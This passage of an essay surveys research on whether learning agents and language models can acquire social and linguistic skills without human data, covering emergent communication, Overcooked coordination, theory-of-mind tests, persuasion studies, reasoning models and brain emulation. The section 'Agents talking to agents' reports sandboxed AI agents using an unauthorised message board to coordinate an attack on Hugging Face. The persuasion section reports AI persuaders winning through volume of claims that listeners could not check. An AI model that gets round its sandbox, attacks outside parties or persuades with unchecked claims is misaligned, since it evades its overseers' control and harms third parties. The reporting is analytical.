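Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, showed what can happen without the right encouragement. They used 64 imaginary objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent, the questioner, had to find out two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape. Only the other agent, the answerer, could see the object, but it didn't know which properties the questioner needed. Each agent could send one symbol in each of two rounds. The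 researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

When both agents had 64 symbols, they got every answer right for the familiar objects. But the answerer mostly ignored the questions. It gave each object its own pairs of symbols, so a filled red triangle could be "14, 31" or "40, 1", with no symbol for red. For the unfamiliar objects, the questioner got both properties right only 25.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. With only three symbols for questions and twelve for answers, just enough to name every property and value, the agents still didn't develop a separate symbol for each.

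The researchers limited the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds, so that it could no longer give a symbol one meaning in the first round and another in the second. The questioner began to use one symbol to ask about shape and another to ask about colour, and the answers had consistent meanings. Success with unfamiliar objects rose to 74.4%. There were only about thirteen of these objects, so the exact figure doesn't mean much, but the improvement is large.

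Kottur and colleagues concluded that a compositional language is only one of many codes that solve the problem, and that agents have no reason to prefer it unless the others are inconvenient. In human languages, limited memory and the need to teach newcomers may make the other codes inconvenient. The same seems to hold for networks, since *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020) reports highly compositional codes in networks that pass their language on to later learners.

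Byrnes claimed that a language model trained on data without grammar would never produce grammar. One commenter cited Mordatch and Abbeel as evidence against this and asked whether a larger version of their experiment would produce a grammatical language. Byrnes replied that their networks have almost nothing in common with language models. In particular, the agents don't imitate anyone, and his claim was about imitation.

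Byrnes is right that a language model trained on data without grammar wouldn't invent one. It learns to reproduce the patterns in its data, so adding grammar would only make its predictions worse. The agents invented a code because it helped them complete their tasks. But this weakens his example as evidence that the brain runs a very different kind of algorithm, because the deaf children in Nicaragua had one another to talk to and a good reason to communicate, and his imaginary language model has neither. A fair comparison of the learning algorithms would require giving a network both.

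It still isn't clear that such a network would invent a grammar. The agents had symbols for a handful of colours, actions and individuals, but nothing like the embedded phrases that the Nicaraguan signers used. A larger experiment could help to answer the commenter's question, but Kottur's results suggest that increasing size alone could make a grammar less likely, because an agent with more symbols and more memory has less need to reuse its symbols.

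### Learning from an expert

The robot in the village would be surrounded by experts in the language and in everything else the villagers do. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) found that ordinary reinforcement learners usually don't make use of the experts around them, and explained why.

Suppose an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, and gets a reward only at the end. It happens to see an expert open the door. A common type of reinforcement learning changes the agent's behaviour in the direction

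∇J = Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) × Rₜ

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the action the agent took in its situation at time t, and Rₜ is the reward it collected afterwards. The rule makes an action more likely if reward followed it. A novice that hasn't reached the goal has received no reward, so every Rₜ is zero, the sum is zero, and the novice learns nothing from watching even a perfect demonstration.

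Ndousse and colleagues solved this by giving the novice a second task, which was to predict what it would see next. Its prediction error was

(1/T) Σ |sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁|

where ŝₜ₊₁ is the predicted view, sₜ₊₁ is the real one and T is the number of steps. An opening door is a surprise whether or not it brings a reward, so the novice now has something to learn from it. To predict its surroundings well, it also has to predict what the expert will do, although nobody has told it which part of the picture is another agent.

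The researchers also designed a world in which copying was worthwhile. Agents had to visit several identical-looking tiles in the right order and were penalized for each mistake, so finding the order on their own brought many penalties. Visible signs of prestige helped novices tell which agents were successful. The agents learned to follow experts, even unfamiliar ones in unfamiliar places. Like the critical learners in Enquist's model, they followed only when it helped. Some eventually did better than the experts. Agents that trained partly with experts and partly alone kept what they had learned, and when tested alone they did better than agents that had always been alone.

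Agents can sometimes learn to follow others without the extra prediction task. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues mention agents that readily learned to follow a better-informed agent through a maze. But according to Ndousse and colleagues, novices in that earlier work did better than solitary learners only when the expert had information the novices couldn't observe. Following such an expert brings a quick and obvious reward, so it is easier to learn than acquiring a skill from an expert that merely performs it well.

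Avishkar Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to learn a new route from a single demonstration (*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, 2022; journal version 2023). The agents had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional landscape. They learned to follow an expert that knew the order, then repeat the route after it had gone. The network's connections stayed fixed during the test, so it must have held the route in its short-term memory. The agents could also learn from a person controlling the expert's figure, although their training had included no human data.

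The researchers found that training had to include several things besides other agents and a reward:

- a memory that lasted through the episode
- an expert that was sometimes present and sometimes absent, so that the agent had to remember what it had seen
- an extra task that made the agent keep track of where others were
- landscapes and tasks that became harder as the agent improved

The third item is very similar to what Ndousse's team added, and both resemble the bias towards faces and voices that Heyes thinks babies inherit. A few lines of code can define a task that makes a network attend to other agents, so these results support her view that the inherited part could be small. They also suggest that a learner without that part may not notice that it has teachers.

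Copying a route is much simpler than working out what somebody means. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) built a set of test environments, *The SocialAI School*, around the ideas of Tomasello and the psychologist Jerome Bruner. In some, a scripted character points at the object an agent should use. Reinforcement learners followed the pointing in situations they had practised but not in new ones. They had learned what to do when a particular character pointed at particular objects, but not that people point to tell each other something. A robot trained with the goat might look at it when a villager pointed, but ignore a villager pointing at the well.

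A wider range of situations might help agents that start without human data become socially intelligent. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) provides a larger setting for experiments with such agents.

### Fitting in with people

An agent that cooperates well with copies of itself may cooperate badly with anyone else. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, showed this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and deliver as many onion soups as they can before time runs out. Agents trained by playing with copies of themselves did extremely well when paired with each other. When a human replaced one of them, the score fell sharply. People did better with an agent that had practised with a model of human players.

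This happens because copies can settle on any habit that suits them both. For example, two agents might always go clockwise around a counter and never learn what to do if somebody comes the other way. Going anticlockwise would work just as well, so the agents can't learn from the game which way a person will go.

Agents can also learn to work with people without human data. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points and saved each one at the beginning, middle and end of its training. They then trained a new agent to work with all of these, so it had to cope with partners that had different habits, including some that were only half-trained or did nothing useful. When 114 people each played with several kinds of partner, this agent scored significantly higher than agents trained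 by ordinary self-play or with a model of human players, and people strongly preferred it.

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha and colleagues (2025) varied the kitchens instead of the partners. Their agent trained with a single partner in kitchens drawn from billions of possible layouts. Habits that work in only one kitchen are of little use across so many, and the agent learned more general ways of cooperating. It did better with real people than agents trained with the comparison methods.

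In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars on 1.6 billion kilometres of driving among copies of themselves. The resulting driver outperformed the best earlier systems in recorded real-world traffic, although it had never seen human data. However, the researchers rewarded it for behaviour such as staying in its lane and avoiding collisions, and those rewards already contain much of what people expect from one another on the road.

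Self-play has done less well in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players need allies to make much progress, but allies can betray each other because everyone writes their moves in secret and reveals them together. In these experiments, players can't exchange messages, so they have to show their intentions through their moves.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent, DORA, without data from human games. It played a two-player version of Diplomacy better than any human. In the full game, its play was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games. Each kind of agent had its own conventions about what a move meant and whom to trust.

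The following year, many of the same researchers trained an agent called Diplodocus, which also improved through self-play but stayed close to human habits. In simplified form, it tried to maximise

expected score − λ × D(π, τ)

where π is the agent's own way of playing, τ is a network's imitation of human play, and D measures how far the two differ. If λ is zero, the agent ignores human habits, and if λ is very large, it only imitates. The researchers entered two versions of Diplodocus, along with DORA, in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. An equal share of the points would be about 14%.

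| Agent | Use of human games | Average score against people |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, with a high λ | Kept closer to human play | About 27% |
| Diplodocus, with a low λ | Kept less close to human play | About 26% |
| DORA | None | About 13% |

Both versions of Diplodocus had a higher average score than anyone who played more than two games. DORA did about as well as an average player. That is respectable for an agent that had never encountered a human move, but far below what the same approach achieved with two players.

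In cooking and driving, the task rules out most bad behaviour. An agent that has learned to cope with many partners or many layouts can also cope with a person. Diplomacy depends much more on local conventions, which an agent can't work out from the rules. Words are an extreme case, because the robot could never learn from self-play what the villagers call a goat. But it could learn in simulation how to cooperate and how to learn from an expert, and then pick up the local words and customs from the villagers. Bhoopchand's agents did a very simple version of this when they learned a route from a person.

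### How much the designers supplied

None of the networks were trained with human examples, except Diplodocus and the agents that practised with models of people. But their designers knew a lot about the problems and built some of that knowledge into the experiments, including some help that a child doesn't get.

| Experiment | Help that a child doesn't get |
|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | Agents received the position, speed and size of objects in view, and knew who was on which team. During training, a second network that could see the whole scene judged how well they were doing. |
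| Mordatch and Abbeel's code | Every agent had its own clear channel. The simulation could calculate how a small change in a speaker's symbol would affect everyone's final reward, and corrected the speaker accordingly. |
| Ndousse's experts | The experts were always pursuing the same kind of reward as the novice, so there was little danger of copying something irrelevant. |

Mordatch and Abbeel's method gives agents especially detailed correction, because it calculates which changes to a speaker's message would have helped the listener. A child who is misunderstood may see that something went wrong, but she can't look inside the listener's brain to find out which change in her pronunciation would have helped.

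This help takes up very little space. The hide-and-seek reward and the extra prediction task would each fit in a short paragraph. Even with all this help included, the learner's starting program would be tiny compared with the 64 megabytes of the functional genome. The simulated worlds took far more code, but a robot in a real village wouldn't need them. So the experiments support the view that a socially intelligent learner could start from a short program.

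The experiments are less encouraging about how easily anyone could find such a program. Ndousse's team started with a standard learner, saw that it ignored the experts, worked out the reason mathematically and added the missing part. Turing imagined an experimenter improving a child machine in this way. But each repair dealt with one failure in one small world. A learner that could manage in the village might need three more such repairs or three hundred, and these experiments give no good way to estimate the number.

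The designers also chose the agents' goals. Hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and cooks for delivering soup, and they dealt with others only as far as this helped. Byrnes expects a general learner to acquire social skills this way, and within these games it did. No agent was rewarded for company itself, so the experiments don't show how much further a learner would get if, like the child, it wanted to be understood even when this served no other goal.

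## Language models: short code trained on human culture

The program that trains a language model is about as short as the ones in those experiments, but the model learns from a large share of everything people have written down. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published llm.c, which trains a copy of OpenAI's early model GPT-2 in about 1,000 lines of the programming language C, without any machine-learning library. At forty characters a line, that is 40 kilobytes. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, which would take someone about 340,000 years to read aloud at 150 words a minute without a break.

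The trained model is also far bigger than the program that produces it. The roboticist Brooks writes in *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink* that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, has 700 gigabytes of connection strengths. That is almost 6,000 times the storage Turing thought his machine would need.

| Item | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's training program | 40 KB |
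| Functional part of the human genome | 64 MB |
| Turing's guess for a machine that plays his game well | 125 MB |
| GPT-3.5 after training | 700 GB |
| Qwen3's training text, at four bytes per token | 144 TB |

A company training a large model uses much more code than this, but most of the extra code spreads the work over thousands of chips. The omitted code that selects and cleans the text matters more, because it contains people's judgments about what is worth reading.

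The program shows the model a stretch of text, asks it for the probability of each possible next token, and adjusts its connections to reduce the average error

L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next and N is the number of tokens. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.25, the error is 2 bits, and at 0.5 it is 1 bit. The formula contains nothing about grammar or people. But suppose the text reads: "Anna put the bread in the cupboard and went out. Ben moved it to the oven. Anna came back and looked for it in the". Most writers would continue with "cupboard". A model that tracks only the bread will expect "oven", and one that also tracks what Anna has seen will make a smaller error. So predicting text can reward something like theory of mind. It can also reward memorising stories of this type, which psychologists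 have been publishing since the 1980s.

People who think a general learner is enough can cite the 40 kilobytes of code as evidence. Brooks remembers shouting in hiring meetings at MIT in the early 2000s over whether statistical approaches to language would ever produce anything useful. Followers of the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that they wouldn't, because learners need an inborn universal grammar. Brooks thinks ChatGPT proved them wrong. He leaves open whether children need such a grammar, since ChatGPT had far more text to learn from than any child.

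People who credit culture can point to the 144 terabytes of training data. Evans and colleagues call language models the "cultural ratchet made computationally active", borrowing Tomasello's term for cumulative culture. People who credit the short code and people who credit culture are both describing language models accurately. Byrnes, who thinks brains learn in a very different way, wouldn't accept language models as an example of his simple core.

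### Does a language model have an upbringing?

Engineers usually train a language model in three stages, which differ in how much anyone responds to what the model does. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word in existing text. It receives trillions of corrections, but the text stays the same whatever the model guesses. This stage therefore involves no developmental shaping, which requires interaction with caregivers, peers or trainers. The closest human comparison is the American babies who watched Mandarin speakers on video and showed no measurable learning. The model does learn, but from tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of words.

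The second stage is instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to requests. An early example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022. They hired about forty people, who wrote example answers among other tasks, and trained the model on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. These people taught the model by demonstration, but at this stage they didn't respond to its mistakes.

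In the third stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people ranked the model's own answers, between four and nine for each of about 33,000 prompts. A second network learned to predict the rankings, and its predictions served as the model's rewards. This stage is the most like an upbringing, and Evans and colleagues compare it to a parent correcting a child.

Turing's observation about rewards and punishments applies to this feedback, though. There are 362,880 ways to rank nine answers, so one ranking conveys at most 18.5 bits, and all 33,000 rankings convey at most 76 kilobytes. That is about twice the size of Karpathy's program and a negligible fraction of the text. Even so, people preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The feedback probably selected among ways of behaving that the model had already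 learned from text, since it contained too little information to have taught the model much about people. Companies have since used much more feedback, some of it from other models.

Developers also train models by rewarding correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. No person reacts to the model here either, so it learns by trial and error, as the hide-and-seek agents did, but without opponents.

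A language model therefore gets most of its information from the stage with no interaction. But the text from that stage is full of other people's interactions, including parents correcting children, teachers explaining things and strangers arguing. Heyes thinks children learn to read minds largely through conversation, and the model has an enormous number of conversations to learn from, although it took part in none of them.

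### Learning from a child's share of words

A commenter on Brooks's essay suggested that language models are getting better at language when they need less data and fewer parameters for the same performance. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that Alex Warstadt and colleagues started in 2023, tests how well models can do with less data. Entrants try to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by age thirteen. A stricter version allows only 10 million. The training text includes speech to children, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles.

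One of the tests uses pairs of sentences such as "The goats near the well are thirsty" and "The goats near the well is thirsty". A model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, and guessing would score 50%. The winner of the first 100-million-word contest scored about 85%, and the organisers reported that its design outperformed models trained on trillions of words. So a network with no built-in grammar can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears. This narrows the gap that Brooks left open for Chomsky but doesn't close it, because the winning models were trained on the same text hundreds of times, while a child hears most sentences once.

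The competition also shows that a better algorithm can learn more from the same text. The most successful entries changed the network's design or its prediction task. Many others imitated an upbringing by giving the model simple sentences first and harder ones later, as parents are thought to do, but this mostly failed.

Small models learned much less about the world than about grammar. The 2024 round added a test of whether a model can pick which of two sentences makes sense in a given situation, including social situations such as one person helping or deceiving another. That year's winner scored well over 80% on grammar but less than 60% on this test. Guessing scores 50% on both. A child who has heard the same number of words understands helping and deceiving very well, because she has done both. None of the entries that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' own baseline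 models, though one might expect pictures to make up some of the difference.

A language model needs relatively few of its trillions of training words to learn how sentences work. Most of the rest seem to replace the experience that a child gets from living with people.

A model already trained on all this can learn a new language quickly. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues (2023) tested models on Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Google later gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. With these, the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues (2024) found that nearly all the benefit of the grammar book came from its translated examples rather than its explanations.

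A robot with such a model might therefore learn the villagers' language from a linguist's notes. But a linguist would first have to live in the village and work out what people meant when they pointed at goats.

### Reading minds in stories and in conversation

The story of Anna and the bread is a false-belief test, which most children pass by about age five. The psychologist Michal Kosinski wrote forty such tests and reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds had solved in earlier research.

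The usual objection is that the model was trained on thousands of similar stories and recognises the pattern. Tomer Ullman (2023) tested this by making small changes to the stories. In one, a woman called Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If she can't see inside, she should expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered that she would think it contained chocolate. Newer models may answer correctly, but Ullman's paper may have been in their training data.

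Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by generating new stories. Their program, ExploreToM, tracks what each character knows and searches for plots that are difficult for a model. On some sets of these stories, GPT-4o was right only 9% of the time. Because the program was searching for failures, this isn't an average score, and nobody has searched as hard for stories that confuse people. But the result shows that models could do well on the familiar tests and still be unreliable.

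A model may also infer what someone believes but fail to use that inference to predict what they will do. Yuling Gu and colleagues (2024) gave models a story in which a shopper carries a can of crisps to the till, and the can contains mould. GPT-4o correctly answered more than 95% of questions such as "Does she know about the mould?", but it was right only about half the time when asked whether the shopper would pay or complain. When the prompt included its earlier answer about her knowledge, its score on predicting behaviour rose to over 93%. Often failing to use such inferences without a reminder would be a serious handicap in live conversation.

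*DialToM* (2026) tests how well models forecast the way a dialogue will develop, and grades their reasoning as well as their answers. Each problem has a profile of a speaker's mental state, such as what the speaker believes, wants and trusts, with one correct option and three distractors. Another model grades the reasoning on four scales, whether or not the answer was right. On one scale, reasoning that chooses an option mainly because it is about a similar topic gets zero, and reasoning that checks whether the option is consistent with the profile gets full marks. This directly addresses the objection that models may be relying on familiar patterns, though a model could also learn to write reasoning that scores well.

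Matthew Riemer and colleagues (2025) object that in most of these tests the model only watches other people. They distinguish predicting what someone will do from adapting to it. In repeated games such as rock-paper-scissors, several of the best openly available models could often predict a partner's behaviour but failed to use the prediction to their advantage, even when the partner followed an extremely simple strategy.

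Jared Moore and colleagues (2026) tested this more thoroughly in *LLMs Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. A persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by deciding which facts to reveal, and the best facts to reveal depended on what the target already knew and cared about. Language models did very well when the researchers gave them this information. When they had to ask for it, they did worse than chance against a target that made only rational inferences, while humans did moderately well. But when the target was a real person, the models were more persuasive than humans in every condition. They could persuade people without the mind-reading that the task was designed to measure.

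Turing's own test is also a live conversation. In the early results that Brooks quotes, GPT-4 passed as human in 41% of games in 2023, and real people did in 63%. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was which. The participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to act like a shy young person who knew internet slang, and 36% of the time when it didn't. Whoever wrote those instructions supplied the model with a small amount of social knowledge.

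Developers have since replaced the models used in these tests, so the scores are weak evidence of the limits of current ones. The differences between the tests are more informative, because they show that a model can do well when it is given the relevant facts about a person and badly when it has to find them out.

### Persuading strangers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured a social skill, persuasion, by its effect on people. In four experiments, 6,923 participants chatted by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had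 chatted about something unrelated. The AI systems included several versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

The elite debaters, four of them world champions, voted on which topics to use, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a £1,000 prize.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | Further points gained by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
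| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but they remained well behind it. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments reliably did better than the AI average.

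In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Claude increased donations by 21 pence on average and the canvassers by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters may have come from writing more and faster, rather than from understanding listeners better. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its advantage disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups this number closely predicted how persuasive they were. The total number of claims predicted this better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also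 very poor at noticing when a persuader was making things up.

The AI's advantage over experts therefore seems to come mainly from typing speed and general knowledge. Even when slowed down, the language model matched some of the best debaters in the world, which would have been very surprising in 2020. But the result doesn't show whether it worked out what each listener would find convincing. It may not have needed to, because someone who offers 37 reasons has a good chance of including one that works on a given listener.

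Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. All the conversations were also in writing and between strangers, whereas the girl in the village will mostly deal with people who have known her for years and can see her face.

### Do reasoning models argue with themselves?

Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before they answer. If Evans and colleagues are right that rewarding these models only for correct answers leads them to debate with themselves, a learner can discover something social by learning to solve problems.

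The evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), by Kim, Lai and colleagues, including Evans and Agüera y Arcas. The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models from the same families. Another language model counted four conversational behaviours in the written reasoning: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them.

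After the researchers controlled for length, R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to include questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to include a shift of perspective. They don't list conflict between perspectives, which one would expect to be central to a debate, among R1's significant increases. QwQ did show more of this conflict, by 29 points.

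The judge also divided each train of thought into separate voices and gave each one a personality. In a test on transcripts of real debates without speakers' names, it assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This shows that the judge can separate real speakers, but the test can't show that a text contains more than one speaker when a single writer changes her mind.

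The second experiment is harder to dismiss. Kim and colleagues looked inside a smaller model trained on R1's output and found a pattern of activity associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They strengthened the pattern while the model played Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. The model's reasoning also contained more questions and many more checks of its work, so the surprise may have helped simply by prompting those checks. Suppressing the pattern lowered accuracy only to 23.8%, which suggests that it had contributed little before it was strengthened.

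In the third experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, with the reward

0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × correct format

Over 250 training steps, the model's accuracy at Countdown rose from almost zero to about 58%. Questions and conflicting perspectives also became more common, though the training didn't reward them directly. The claim that debate emerges from the reward is based on these results.

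But Qwen-2.5-3B had already been trained on a lot of text. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used the same model and game, and found that the model already checked its results and abandoned bad approaches before it received any rewards. Llama-3.2-3B, a model of similar size, rarely did either. After identical training, Qwen scored about 60% on the game and Llama only 30%. Llama caught up when the researchers showed it examples of this kind of reasoning before the reinforcement learning, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. Gandhi and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model already sometimes produces.

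*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) detected self-reflection even earlier, in a model trained on 198 billion tokens without any rewards. Self-reflection can be rare at that stage. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found it, unprompted, in about 0.6% of a text-trained model's answers to maths problems.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced one sign of this behaviour, the word "wait". It examined 18 cases in which researchers had applied reinforcement learning to models that hardly ever wrote the word. Accuracy typically rose by about 43 percentage points, but in 17 of the cases the models still hardly ever wrote it. In OLMo-3, whose developers published its intermediate stages, "wait" became about a hundred times more common during a middle stage of training that included examples of written reasoning. When a model already used the word, reinforcement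 learning could make it much more common or eliminate it, depending on the training method.

A model can reconsider without writing "wait", so this doesn't rule out other forms of debate emerging from rewards. Kou and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with automated judges. According to one judge, a model revised its reasoning less often after reinforcement learning, while human experts found that it did so more often, even though the judge had agreed with people reasonably well sentence by sentence. Kim and colleagues found that their judge agreed substantially with a human rater and a second model, but such a check wouldn't necessarily catch this kind of error.

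R1 itself is a poor example of a model learning to debate without being taught. DeepSeek's developers reported in 2025 that they first trained it on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking. An earlier version, R1-Zero, had no such examples, but it had also learned from human text.

It is also unclear how much the debating helps. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most reflections in reasoning models neither changed the answer nor improved performance much. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović and Patel, 2025) found that R1 tends to return to ideas it has already explored, and that thinking for longer can make its results worse. But Kim and colleagues found that small models learned Countdown faster if they were first trained on solutions written as conversations. After 150 steps, a Llama model first trained on conversations reached 40%, while one first trained on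 solutions to the same problems in a single voice reached about 18%.

The best explanation of all this is that models pick up the human habit of arguing with oneself from the many examples in people's writing, and that rewards then strengthen it. Even if the habit is a good way to solve problems, as it may well be, these models learned it from people, much as a child might.

### Agents talking to agents

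Groups of deployed agents offer larger and stranger examples. In July 2026, OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to keep them apart. The agents communicated anyway through an unauthorised message board, which they used to organise an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate for a total of six days, including Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts of human-level AI used the evolution and lifetime anchors. Their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do.

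Greenblatt (2026), a co-investigator, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents used the board between 7 and 13 July and coordinated research efforts lasting several days. None of the experiments without human data produced cooperation close to this scale. The agents in those experiments needed special rewards to develop a few symbols for colours and directions, whereas OpenAI's agents could share results and divide up work without training for this situation.

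They could do so because they already had a language and knew what a message board was for. The models behind such agents were trained on many discussions in which programmers report problems, post partial solutions and build on each other's work. Agents that run on the same model also have an advantage over strangers, because each is likely to write what the others expect. The cooks that trained with copies of themselves in Overcooked worked together extremely well for the same reason, but did badly with people. A group of 1,200 similar agents is therefore an easy test of cooperation, even if the result is alarming.

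Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, looks more like a society. Evans and colleagues see it as an early glimpse of a future in which billions of minds interact. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) covers its first twelve days, when 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments appeared. Agents discussed their memories, their security and whether they remained the same individual from one session to the next.

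It isn't clear how much of this the agents wrote on their own. The security company Wiz found in February 2026 that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site couldn't check whether an account belonged to an agent or a person. Most of the agents in Lewis's data ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent on a regular schedule. Ning Li used this schedule to test for human involvement in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), since an agent posting by itself should post at regular intervals and a person's intervention would disturb them. Li concluded that none of the episodes that made Moltbook famous had clearly started with an agent acting alone.

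Lewis focuses on three agents whose precise timing, she argues, rules out a human operator. The timing is good evidence about who was posting but weaker evidence about where the ideas came from, because each time an OpenClaw agent wakes, it loads a file describing its character, which may include text its owner wrote. Lewis doesn't claim that the agents were free of human influence, and one of her main findings is that they relied heavily on human culture.

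For example, some agents adapted a method from Islamic scholarship to decide which downloaded skills and stored memories they could trust. Scholars judged a saying attributed to the Prophet Muhammad partly by whether each person in the chain that had passed it on was reliable. The agents applied the same test to chains of software and files. This use of the method was clever and possibly new. But human scholars had worked out more than a thousand years earlier that strangers can mislead you and that a report is only as good as the people who passed it on. They had written this down, so the agents didn't have to discover it.

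## Copying a brain instead of designing a learner

Whole-brain emulation would copy a human brain, including its social abilities, instead of training a model on what people have written. Engineers therefore wouldn't have to decide whether Tomasello or Heyes is right about where those abilities come from.

The age of the brain would matter. If engineers scanned the girl in the village on the day she arrived, the copy would have everything she had inherited, but the villagers would still need to teach it their language. If they waited until she was twenty, the copy could gossip with the neighbours straight away. Only the younger copy would help to settle the dispute, because researchers could start it several times from the same state and give each run a different upbringing. This would be cruel, but it would be a far better experiment than the one in Romania.

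A program that copied an adult brain would be far longer than a seed algorithm. Its contents would have to be read out of a brain, rather than written by a programmer. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, cite an estimate of 164 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, in the human neocortex alone. If each synapse takes 37 bits to identify the neuron it leads to and another 5 to record its strength, the list would fill about 860 terabytes, some 13 million times the size of the functional part of the human genome.

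### What an emulation requires

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the method in 2008 in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap. The steps are roughly these:

1. Preserve the brain. Chemicals fix the tissue in place so that it doesn't decay. This would kill a living person, so the owner has to be dead or dying already.
2. Scan it. A machine cuts the tissue into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and an electron microscope photographs each one.
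3. Trace the wiring. Software follows every neuron from slice to slice and marks its synapses. A fibre one millimetre long can cross 50,000 images, and a mistake in any of them can cut it short or attach it to the wrong cell, so people have to check the results.
4. Work out how each cell and synapse behaves. The images show where a synapse is but little of its chemistry. Researchers need other evidence of how strongly it acts on the next cell and how experience changes it.
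5. Run the simulation.
6. Connect it to a body, real or simulated, and to surroundings that respond to it. For a human being, those surroundings have to include other people.

The simplest common model of a neuron that fires treats the cell as a leaky container for electric charge:

τ du/dt = −(u − u₀) + RI

Here u is the voltage across the cell's membrane, u₀ is its resting value, I is the current arriving from other neurons, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how quickly the charge leaks away. When u reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. A computer can simulate each millisecond of this with 4 to 40 operations.

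Real neurons also have branches that process signals separately, and synapses that change with use. An emulation that left out these synaptic changes might recognise everyone the girl had known, but it could never get to know anyone new.

### How much detail is enough?

Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be copied, from whole brain regions down to quantum effects. Most participants at the workshop that preceded their roadmap guessed that one of three middle levels would be enough.

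| Level | What the simulation tracks | Operations per second for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | Connection strengths and when each neuron fires | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical currents along every branch of each neuron | 10^22 |
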